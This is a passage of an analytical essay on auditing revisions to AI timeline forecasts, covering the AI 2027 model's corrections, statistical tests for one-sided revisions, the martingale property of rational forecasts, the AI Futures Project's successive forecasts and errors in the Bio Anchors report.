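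Random error is another reason the effects of individual changes don't add up to the total shift. The May changes sum to 21 months for the time-horizon variant, but the actual shift was 18. For the benchmarks-and-gaps variant, they sum to 13 months, but the actual shift was 15. Lifland and Jurkovic warn in their changelog that each figure comes from 5,000 simulations and isn't precise to within a month or two. A rough calculation supports this. The standard error of a simulated median is about 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of simulations and f is the probability density at the median. About 5% of the original forecast's probability lay in the four and a half months between its median and the end of 2027, so f is about 0.011 per month and the standard error is about 0.6 months. The difference between the medians of two independent sets of simulations has a standard error of about 0.9 months,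 so an estimated effect of one month could easily have the wrong sign. Using the same random draws for both sets removes much of this noise. Otherwise, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations.

This is a partial record for the model, with effects in months on the median date.

| Change | Source | Type | Time-horizon variant | Benchmarks and gaps | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
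| Account properly for diminishing returns to research | Johnson | Correction | 13 later | 8 later | Adopted |
| Make superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | Johnson | Judgement | 5 later | 1 earlier | Adopted |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | Johnson | Judgement | 3 later | 2 later | Adopted |
| Raise that share from 50% to 55% | Johnson | Judgement | 1 earlier | 3 earlier | Adopted |
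| Update growth of research workforce | Johnson | Judgement | None | 4 later | Adopted |
| Update growth of computing power | Johnson | Judgement | None | 2 later | Adopted |
| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | Johnson | Judgement | 1 later | 1 later | Adopted |
| Fix interpolation bug | titotal | Correction | 9 later | Not given | Adopted |
| Withdraw argument about release delays | titotal | Correction | None | None | Adopted |
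| Add uncertainty about starting horizon | titotal | Judgement | Not given | Not given | Not adopted |
| Give superexponential growth less weight | titotal | Judgement | Later, size not given | Later, size not given | Rejected |
| Give superexponential growth more weight | Authors | Judgement | Earlier, size not given | Earlier, size not given | Adopted in successor model |
| Fix reasoning about cost and speed | Authors | Correction | Later, size not given | Later, size not given | Noted only |

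The reported nine-month effect of fixing the bug can be checked by hand. With median values, the fix lengthens the superexponential path from about 21 calendar months to 27, and the exponential path from about 40 to 50. The reported effect is between these increases of about 6 and 10 months, as it should be for a mixture of the curves.

The record also needs a column, left out here for space, for the direction in which the parameter itself moved, partly because that direction can depend on how the parameter is written. The old model had a decay rate of 10%, meaning that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its successor expresses this as a growth factor, which would have been 0.90 in the old model and has a median of 0.92 in the new one. One auditor might write that the parameter went up from 0.90 to 0.92, and another that it went down from 10% to 8%. Either way, doublings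 shorten more slowly and the date gets later.

The second row of the table shows another reason to record the direction of both the parameter and the output. The same change delayed one variant's date by five months and seems to have moved the other's slightly earlier, because the two variants had shared a single probability despite starting from different time horizons. An auditor who saw only the parameter's direction might assume that both dates had moved the same way, and nobody could tell from the output's direction alone whether the result made sense. For example, if raising the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs made the date earlier, the code would almost certainly have a bug.

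### The dispute over superexponential growth

Lifland gave the superexponential curve 45% as a compromise. He told AXRP that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little empirical support and many people seemed to disagree, so he gave the two main curves equal weight. titotal considered 45% far too much for a curve with so little support. The authors concluded instead that they should have given it more, and in the successor model Lifland's figure is about 90%. With the bug fixed, the superexponential path is about 23 months shorter than the exponential one, so this revision could make the date much earlier. It is the clearest case in the record of the authors revising in the opposite direction from most of their corrections.

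titotal's most striking objection was mathematical. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months of progress, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling too. That answers the objection. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and by the authors' rule the first of those would take 16 years and the whole path about 163. The example shows that the two parameters can't be changed separately, but it doesn't show that the curve is wrong for an AI that starts at 15 minutes.

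The main argument is that an AI much better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI takes a finite amount of effective compute to build, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland doubted this in the original write-up because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people, and the success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. AI Futures Project answers with a thought experiment about human coders running 100 times faster. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, they need only about a 1.6% chance of success per attempt to succeed 80% of the time.

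The assumption that success can be recognised is a big one for a project that takes years and has vague goals. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, raised a further difficulty. METR's task lengths come from people who finished the task. If one person in 10,000 can do something in an hour and an AI manages it 30% of the time, the AI still falls short of a one-hour horizon at the 50% level. A very capable AI could therefore have a finite measured horizon. Even if the argument for accelerating growth is right, it implies only that growth speeds up eventually. The model's results depend on what happens between 15 minutes and ten years, and growth could stay close to exponential for most of that range. The authors accept that this is conceivable but think a sudden change near the end is unlikely.

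Their other argument does apply to that range. Longer tasks depend more on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one task to another better than specialised knowledge does. So going from a one-year horizon to two years should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

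Lifland tried to put numbers on his intuition before looking at what they implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a growth factor of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He thought the step in weeks would take about two-thirds as much progress as the step in hours, and the step in years about a seventh as much as the step in weeks. He acknowledges that this is one forecaster's intuition.

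Past data don't settle the matter, and both sides say so. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors agree that the recent speedup in METR's trend is weak evidence. After they fixed the interpolation bug, their superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential curve fitted the earliest points worse, but they attribute this largely to luck. Lifland predicts that the curve of AI's success rate against task length should become flatter as AI gets better at long tasks, and checking this could help. By METR's formula, halving the steepness from 1 to 0.5 would raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 4 to 16. Lifland told AXRP that this flattening may not be happening yet.

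The arguments support a good chance of superexponential growth at long horizons, but a much smaller chance at the start. About seven of the sixteen doublings in the original model come before AI reaches a one-week horizon, and Lifland himself expects the effect to become substantial only somewhere between weeks and months. So titotal had a good case against a 45% chance that every doubling, from the first one on, would be 10% quicker than the one before, and the authors have a good case for putting more than 45% on some form of superexponential growth. The 45% and 90% figures also cover different ranges of growth factors. In the original model "superexponential" meant a factor of exactly 0.90, whereas the 90% covers every factor below 1, including 0.99, which would take 68 months to reach a ten-year horizon, compared with 73 for plain exponential growth.

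The record should therefore give this dispute at least three rows: whether growth becomes superexponential, when that starts, and how strong it is. Raising the probability of superexponential growth makes the predicted date earlier. Delaying its start, as the May update did for many runs, makes the date later, and so does weakening the effect by changing its value from 0.90 to 0.92. A single row reading "more superexponential, earlier" would be wrong about the changes to start and strength.

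### Keeping model output apart from the authors' forecasts

Forecasters' own estimates can differ from their models' outputs. In April 2025, the two variants of Lifland's model had medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030. He chose a later date because he expected the factors missing from the model to slow progress more than they sped it up. He had therefore already allowed for part of the delay that later corrections added to the model.

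In July 2025 he moved his overall median for AGI, a later milestone, from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project's account of past forecasts attributes the move to the corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. An auditor who recorded both this move and the corrections that helped cause it would count the corrections twice.

Comparing different summaries of the same output can cause similar trouble. The time-horizon variant's most likely single year was 2026 in April and 2027 in May, while its median went from August 2027 to February 2029. An auditor who compared April's most likely year with May's median would report a delay of more than two years, although neither figure had moved by more than 18 months. Several newspapers covering the successor model made this kind of mistake when they compared the group's old most likely year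 with a new date calculated from median parameters. The authors' overall forecasts are worth recording in a second table, where each entry names its milestone and summary statistic and cites any model revision the forecaster gave as a reason.

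## Testing whether the revisions lean one way

An auditor with a revision record can test whether the signed effects lean in one direction more than chance would produce. The simplest method is the sign test, which ignores the size of each effect and treats its direction as a coin toss. It gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. The p-value should be two-sided, counting lopsided splits in either direction, unless the auditor named a suspected direction before seeing the record.

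If five revisions all move a date later, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031. The usual threshold for significance is p < 0.05, so a record of only five revisions can never be significant. Ten revisions have 1,024 possible sequences of directions, and in 56 of them at least eight revisions move the date later. Doubling 56/1,024 gives 0.11, so the eight-to-two split in the earlier examples could easily be due to chance.

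With a small sample, the test can also miss a real lean. If each revision had a 75% chance of moving the date later, a set of ten would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, because at least nine would have to move it in the same direction. With thirty revisions the chance rises to about 80%, but few models have thirty independent revisions.

### Allowing for size and source

Six of the adopted revisions in the AI 2027 record had a measured effect on the time-horizon variant. Five made the median later, by 13, 9, 5, 3 and 1 months, and one made it a month earlier. A sign test, which leaves out revisions with no effect, gives p = 0.22 for this five-to-one split. But one-month effects are within the simulation's random error, so either of the two could really have the opposite sign. The p-value would fall to 0.031 if all six revisions made the median later, and rise to 0.69 if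 only four did.

A permutation test weighted by size is less fragile. The auditor adds up the signed effects, which here give a net shift of 30 months later, and then computes the total for each of the 64 ways of assigning directions to the same six sizes. Only six assignments give a total of at least 30 months in either direction. In two of them all the revisions agree, and in the other four a single one-month revision disagrees with the rest. The p-value is therefore 6/64, or 0.094, and errors in the one-month signs could only move it between 0.031 and 0.125. For a long record, a computer can try several thousand random assignments instead of all of them. A few big revisions can decide the result of this test, so it makes sense to report the sign test beside it.

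Both tests assume that the directions of the revisions are independent, but in this record they aren't. Five of the six revisions came from Peter Johnson's reading of the model, and someone who understands diminishing returns to research, or who thinks the date is too early, will tend to notice several errors of the same kind. Flipping all of one reviewer's revisions together corrects for this. Johnson's revisions move the date 21 months later in total, and titotal's bug fix moves it 9 months later. With two reviewers there are four possible assignments of direction, two of which are as lopsided as the real one, so p is 0.5. Two reviewers can't produce a lower p, however many errors they find. To get p below 0.05, an auditor would need at least six reviewers whose totals all pointed the same way.

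The same grouping applies to revisions that share any other cause. Forecasters who adopt METR's new task suite may change a doubling time, a starting horizon and a growth curve because of one set of measurements. For the test, these changes are closer to one revision than three.

### Why even odds may be the wrong baseline

The tests so far check whether the record is compatible with revisions being equally likely to move the date earlier or later. That is a reasonable expectation only if the model's errors are balanced and reviewers search for both kinds equally hard. In the earlier model, sixteen errors made the date too early and four made it too late, so an even search would move the date later 80% of the time, and eight out of ten would be expected. A significant result therefore lets us reject the two assumptions together, but doesn't show which of them was false.

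A predicted date can move later without limit but no earlier than today, so large revisions have more room to move it later. Adding uncertainty may also shift the forecast in one direction. Two of Johnson's revisions only widened a parameter's range, and both made the median later in both variants of the model, although some of those effects were small enough to be noise.

Reporting the range of chances consistent with the record is often more useful. If eight out of ten revisions moved the date later, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a revision does so runs from 44% to 97%. That range includes both 50% and the 80% that a lopsided model would produce. The auditor can then argue about which baseline is right instead of assuming 50%.

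### What a rational forecaster should expect

Revisions that respond to new data have a firmer baseline, because probability theory restricts what forecasters can expect of their own future forecasts. The *martingale property* is the rule that a rational forecaster's expected future probability for a fixed event equals the present one. Let A be an event such as "an Automated Coder arrives before 2030", and suppose that next quarter's evidence will take one of several possible forms, each written e. After seeing e, the forecaster will assign A the probability P(A | e). The average of these future probabilities, weighted by how likely each form of evidence is, is

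Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A)

The last step works because exactly one of the possible forms of evidence will appear. If the average differed from P(A), the forecaster would have a reason to change the forecast today.

A rational forecaster can still sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, though people often assume otherwise. Carlsmith (2023) explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the next big AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, your probability of catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. You should therefore expect, with 80% confidence, that the number will soon go up. But it would rise by only 8 points if the model is frighteningly capable and fall by 32 if it isn't, so the expected change is zero.

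A forecast can move predictably away from the outcome the forecaster expects. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, although you will still expect to live. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and catastrophe unlikely could reasonably grow more worried for years.

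The larger such a rise is, the less likely you can consistently expect it to be. If your probability is p and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as high, those cases alone contribute q × x × p to the average, which can't exceed p. So q is at most 1/x. You can't consistently think it more than 50% likely that your probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

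Carlsmith applied this to his own record. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second implies that, if such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely. He isn't sure whether new evidence justified the change or whether he "was just wrong" before, and he advises people in that position to correct the number instead of defending it to stay consistent. I think an auditor should take the same attitude, because a suspicious jump may have corrected a bad forecast.

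The property also concerns the forecaster's own expectations, which may be mistaken. A forecaster who starts from a poor model and treats every piece of evidence correctly will, on average, move towards the truth, which can produce a long run of revisions in one direction. Such a run is evidence against the original model, but it doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster handled the evidence badly.

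### Testing a series of forecasts

If the expected change is zero whatever has happened before, past revisions should not help predict the next one. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turns this into a test by defining a forecast as weakly efficient if its revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

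Suppose a forecaster moves only halfway towards what the evidence supports each quarter. The forecast is 40% when news arrives that justifies 56%, so over three quarters it goes to 48%, 52% and 54%. Then other news justifies 42%, and the forecast goes to 48%, 45% and 43.5%. The revisions are +8, +4, +2, −6, −3 and −1.5 points. Multiplying each by the one before it gives 32, 8, −12, 18 and 4.5, which add up to 50.5. Dividing by 129, the sum of the squares of the first five revisions, gives a slope of 0.39, so each point of revision predicts about 0.4 points more in the same direction next quarter. For an efficient forecaster the slope would average zero. The standard error here is 0.30, so six revisions are too few to rule out chance, even for a forecaster we know is slow.

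This series barely leans overall, because the rises and falls nearly cancel. But an auditor who saw only its first half would find three revisions in the same direction and might suspect selective scrutiny, when the real cause was slow updating, which seems to be common. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters responded slowly to shocks, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. They also found possible signs that forecasters move towards a consensus.

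In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property differently, to make precise the idea that people who are learning should on average become more certain as they change their minds. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose a forecast goes from p to p′. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then (2p − 1)(p − p′), and its expected value is zero because the expected value of p′ is p.

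Their simplest illustration is a bet that two tosses of a coin will both be heads. The probability starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should.

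A forecaster's probability of a milestone might go from 50% to 70%, 40%, 65%, 45% and 60%. The movement is 0.255, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing over five changes. This suggests poor updating, but one series is weak evidence. A rational forecaster who starts from 50% has up to a 5% chance of total movement above some limit. Augenblick and Rabin can prove only that this limit is below 2.07, though they think it is nearer 1.31. To test many series together, the auditor averages the excess movement over all the changes and divides that average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise against this test unless the total movement is at least 3.

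In a set of forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose beliefs moved too much on one question usually had the same problem on others. In Betfair's sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once high-frequency noise was removed.

This measure doesn't test for a lean, because the factor 2p − 1 makes it sensitive to movement towards or away from 50%. A forecast that climbs from 20% to 50% in steps of ten points shows too much movement, while one that climbs from 50% to 80% in the same steps shows too little. To test for a lean, the auditor should average the signed changes. If the auditor suspects that forecasters drift towards some popular figure q, Augenblick and Rabin suggest replacing 2p − 1 with p − q. The average of (p − q)(p − p′) should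 still be zero, and a positive value means that forecasts are moving towards q.

### Why a median date drifts without any bias

All of this holds for the probability of a fixed event. Forecasters of AI mostly publish median arrival dates, and the same rule doesn't apply to medians.

Suppose an Automated Coder has a constant hazard of 10% per year, meaning that if it hasn't arrived yet, it has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. The median wait is ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or about 6.6 years, so at the start of 2026 the median date is in mid-2032. If 2026 passes without an arrival, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date moves to mid-2033. It moves one year later for every year without an arrival. Every revision is in the same direction, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and hasn't changed any assumption.

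The probability of arrival by the end of 2030 starts at 41%. After a year there is a 10% chance that it has risen to 100% and a 90% chance that it has fallen to 34%, which still averages 41%, as it should for a rational forecast. But an auditor who studies a milestone that hasn't arrived yet will see only the drops. Augenblick and Rabin describe the reverse case. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day without one raises his chances very slightly. If he starts at 50%, then in half of all cases the forecast rises every day until he wins. A test that treated each day as a separate observation would find overwhelming evidence against this forecast, even though it was perfectly rational.

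Switching from the median to the mean doesn't help much. A mean arrival date obeys the martingale property, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of means can be very likely for some rational forecaster, because a tiny chance of an extremely distant date can balance almost any series of changes. We can't tell whether a change in the mean was large without knowing how much variance the forecaster expected.

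A practical test compares the new forecast with the old one after removing the dates that have already passed. If the old forecast gave probability q to an arrival by now and nothing arrived, the median it implies today is the date by which it originally gave a probability of 50% + q/2, and only movement beyond that date is a revision. In the example, q is 10%, and the 55th percentile of the 2026 forecast is exactly one year after its median.

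### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The table lists the AI Futures Project's forecasts separately for each milestone. The milestones after the Automated Coder are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace a company's researchers as well as its coders, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. In the group's older forecasts, "AGI" means TED-AI. The forecasts are the forecasters' overall views, not the raw output of their model.

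| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
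| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Even copying these figures takes care. The AI Futures Project's April update gives Lifland's starting point as early 2032, but the December post gave it as mid 2032. His forecast moved by about one and a half years or by two, depending on which starting point an auditor uses.

The passage of time explains almost none of the movement. In December, Lifland put the chance of an Automated Coder before mid-2027 at 10%, so a few months without one should have shifted his median very little. Any shift should also have been towards later dates, but all three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier.

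The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later in December 2025 mostly because it improved its model, which it says changed its views more than new evidence did. Forecasters can't know in advance which errors will turn up, but they can still allow for them. Lifland did this in April 2025 by choosing a later date than his model gave. He did it again in December, moving from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. If corrections to a model usually push its forecasts in one direction, the martingale property implies that forecasters should make such an adjustment early. The next three updates, however, moved the dates earlier.

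In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information, that he would revisit his forecast in one to three months, and that he expected to revise it towards somewhat shorter timelines. Taken at face value, he seems to have known which way his forecast should move without yet moving it. His position could still be rational, in the way that Carlsmith describes, if he also saw a small chance of a larger move towards later dates. Nobody can check whether he did, because he published neither the chances nor the sizes of the possible revisions.

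He also wrote down some rules that are easier to use. He thought AI progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, but said he would move to earlier dates if the benchmark trends, especially time horizons, kept up their pace. They had done so by April, and he cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because he stated the rule before the data came in, it is hard to argue that the group picked the evidence to suit the result. That defense is weaker for his lower requirement for an Automated Coder, which none of the rules mentioned.

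The August change was small. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. Brendan Halstead gave a median of January 2029, but this was his first forecast, so it isn't a revision. The group also changed what it was forecasting. Its members had never agreed whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project explains that from August they assumed development would go as fast as is technically feasible. For anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown, that alone makes the date earlier. The forecasts before and after August don't quite describe the same event, so the martingale property doesn't apply between them.

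The biggest surprise came in November, when the milestone also changed again. Lifland's August date of January 2030 can't be compared directly with the new date of 2027, because the old date was for an Automated Coder and the new one is for a SAR. Kokotajlo's forecasts can be compared directly. In August he gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland and colleagues report that in November he and his co-authors all thought a SAR was likely in 2027. They also gave between a 35% and 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

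Lifland's August and November forecasts can be compared on one fixed event, the arrival of the Automated Coder before 2028. In August, he gave the Automated Coder a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a median of January 2030. A straight line between them gives about a 19% chance of arrival before 2028. Since a SAR can do everything an Automated Coder can, his November view implies a chance above 50%. The probability rose by a factor of at least 2.6. By Carlsmith's limit, he should have given at most a 38% chance to a rise that large, so the revision is big but compatible with his August forecast.

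The model itself did worse. Its most aggressive distribution, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than 4% probability to the 1.7-fold speedup that the group inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A group tracking ten independent quantities would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such surprise by luck alone. But the speedup from AI is one of the main things this model exists to predict, so I wouldn't discount the miss much for that reason. The uncertainty in the measurement is a better reason for caution. METR's central estimate was that progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 times to 3 times. If the 80% is applied on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate implies an AI speedup of about 1.7 (2^0.8), and the low end implies only about 1.2 (1.3^0.8).

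In one response, the group kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a SAR in the remaining futures was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date became later, because those futures had been accelerating less steeply. This kind of filtering automatically satisfies the martingale property, which means that the filtered forecasts, averaged over everything METR might have reported, equal the original forecast. But so few futures remained that the answer depends on the extreme tail of distributions that the forecasters had largely guessed, and a distribution that fits well in the middle can be badly wrong in the tail. The group also used several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in 2027, and one gave mid 2028.

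Outside evidence also changed direction over the same period. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which gave some support to the later dates forecast in December. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July. By November, the speedup inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who followed this evidence would have moved their forecast later and then earlier, roughly as the group did.

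The series contains only four updates. Three made the dates earlier and one made them later, which gives p = 0.63 on a sign test. Without the December update, the remaining three all made the dates earlier, but p is still 0.25. Counting the two forecasters and two milestones separately would add observations but not much information, since both forecasters were reacting to the same news with the same model.

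The forecasters' older medians make a longer series, although the wording of the milestone varies. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, then back to 2033 and 2035, and then moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. After the first revision, five of the seven later ones went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were decided by a coin toss, at least five would match 23% of the time. Lifland thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That explanation is more revealing than the count, and it sounds like the drift towards consensus that Nordhaus and Durlauf suspected.

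The forecasts rule out that this group only revises towards later dates. If METR's estimate is roughly right, they also show that the group's model was too confident about the near future. But they can't show whether the group tends to revise in one direction. Even a 75% tendency to revise one way would need about thirty independent updates to be reasonably sure of detection, which is more than seven years at the planned rate of one per quarter. Augenblick and Rabin's test would need about as many updates, since Lifland's jump from 19% to 50% contributes only about 0.1 to the required movement of 3. The group could speed this up by publishing probabilities each quarter for many fixed events, including benchmark scores and company revenues that will be known within months, and by keeping the wording of each event the same.

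## Telling a one-sided search from a one-sided model

To tell whether a model had more errors of one kind or its reviewers looked harder for that kind, an auditor needs to know about the errors nobody found. Later data can expose some of them. The auditor can also plant known errors to measure how often reviewers find each kind, and use the overlap between two reviewers' lists to estimate how many errors both missed.

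### What later data showed about Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors in 2020, so it is old enough to check. It estimates when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model takes the gap between the computation used to train GPT-3, about 10^23 operations, and the amount that transformative AI would need, then divides it by the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra estimated the amount needed in six ways, for example from the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and took a weighted average. According to Astral Codex Ten's first essay on the report, *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

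Astral Codex Ten's retrospective compared the growth Cotra and Davidson expected with figures John Crox took from Epoch AI's data.

| Growth per year | Expected | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The smaller errors were in the same direction. For instance, the forecasts ignored that companies were lengthening their training runs. Crox's re-run of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, found a larger gap, about 12 times a year against 2.5.

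A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows at a constant 3.6 times a year, the uncorrected rate, covering that distance takes 21.6 years. Correcting only algorithmic progress shortens this to 13.1 years, and correcting only computing power shortens it to 17.9. Correcting both raises growth to 10.7 times a year and shortens the time to 11.7 years. Cotra's median was later than any of these because her model assumes that growth in spending slows.

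Some of the gap may come from changes in the world after 2020, but most of it probably doesn't. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes the standard estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. That estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023, and most of that period had passed before Cotra finished her report. The model was wrong about a trend already under way, although the best measurement of it came later.

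The later data are estimates too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which range from about 2.8× to 4× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the 2025 post, argues for 16× to 60×, counting improvements made after the main training run and measuring how little computation later models need to match an existing capability. It drew the objection that its result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computation to compensate for inefficient algorithms. Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice Cotra's 1.3×, so the direction of her error is much more certain than its size.

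This comparison tests only the speed. Nobody can measure the distance until someone builds transformative AI, and errors in estimating it may partly cancel. Three of Cotra's anchors assume that AI must learn to plan over seconds, much longer periods, or years. Astral Codex Ten argues that the first was too low and the last too high, but that using only the most plausible anchor would hardly change the result.

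An auditor should compare every input with later data, including inputs that no critic mentioned. Checking only the inputs in the revision record would repeat any bias in the original search.

### What the critics attacked

Most critics of Bio Anchors focused on other issues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that either existing methods would work quickly or people would find better ones before the 2050s. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that most of his critique concerned assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the report did.

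The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He added, almost as an aside, that readers should also distrust its forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to be the important error. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, correctly argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, although he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that should have been distributions.

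In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements before noticing that they shortened the timeline. Auditors rarely get such a direct account of how someone searched, but no one except Hobbhahn can confirm it.

Other critics argued in the opposite direction. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected nine criticisms of the anchor based on all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Seven implied that AI would need more computation or arrive later, and two implied the reverse. Four of the nine concerned the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. For one of those four, estimates ran from 5 × 10^27 operations to 4 × 10^29 or more, but even 4 × 10^29 would add less than one part in 200 billion to the original estimate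 of 10^41. Cotra had given the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%.

Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's takeoff model, which built on Cotra's, gave five arguments for later dates. Together, these two sources contain twelve arguments for higher computation requirements or later dates and two in the other direction, yet later data suggest that both models' dates were already too late. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled constantly hearing from her own circle that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short. An auditor could therefore have found a strong lean in either direction, depending on which critics they chose to read.

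The best clue was Cotra's statement in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. If reviewers had started with the inputs that had received the least work, they would have looked first at the one with the largest known error.

Reviewers may still have missed others. In early 2026, *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten relayed a point from David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at the slow rate Cotra used, a doubling of efficiency every two and a half years, algorithms improve 256-fold in twenty years, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Her method therefore couldn't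 detect a change almost as large as the quantity it was estimating. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked whether everyone had missed this.

### How far guesses about motive help

In the discussion of the retrospective, one reader suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less settled the date in advance. On this view, if Cotra had set algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer. The reader didn't allege deliberate deception, but noted that Cotra's later revision followed the general change in opinion, even though she said it came mostly from thinking and talking, not from events.

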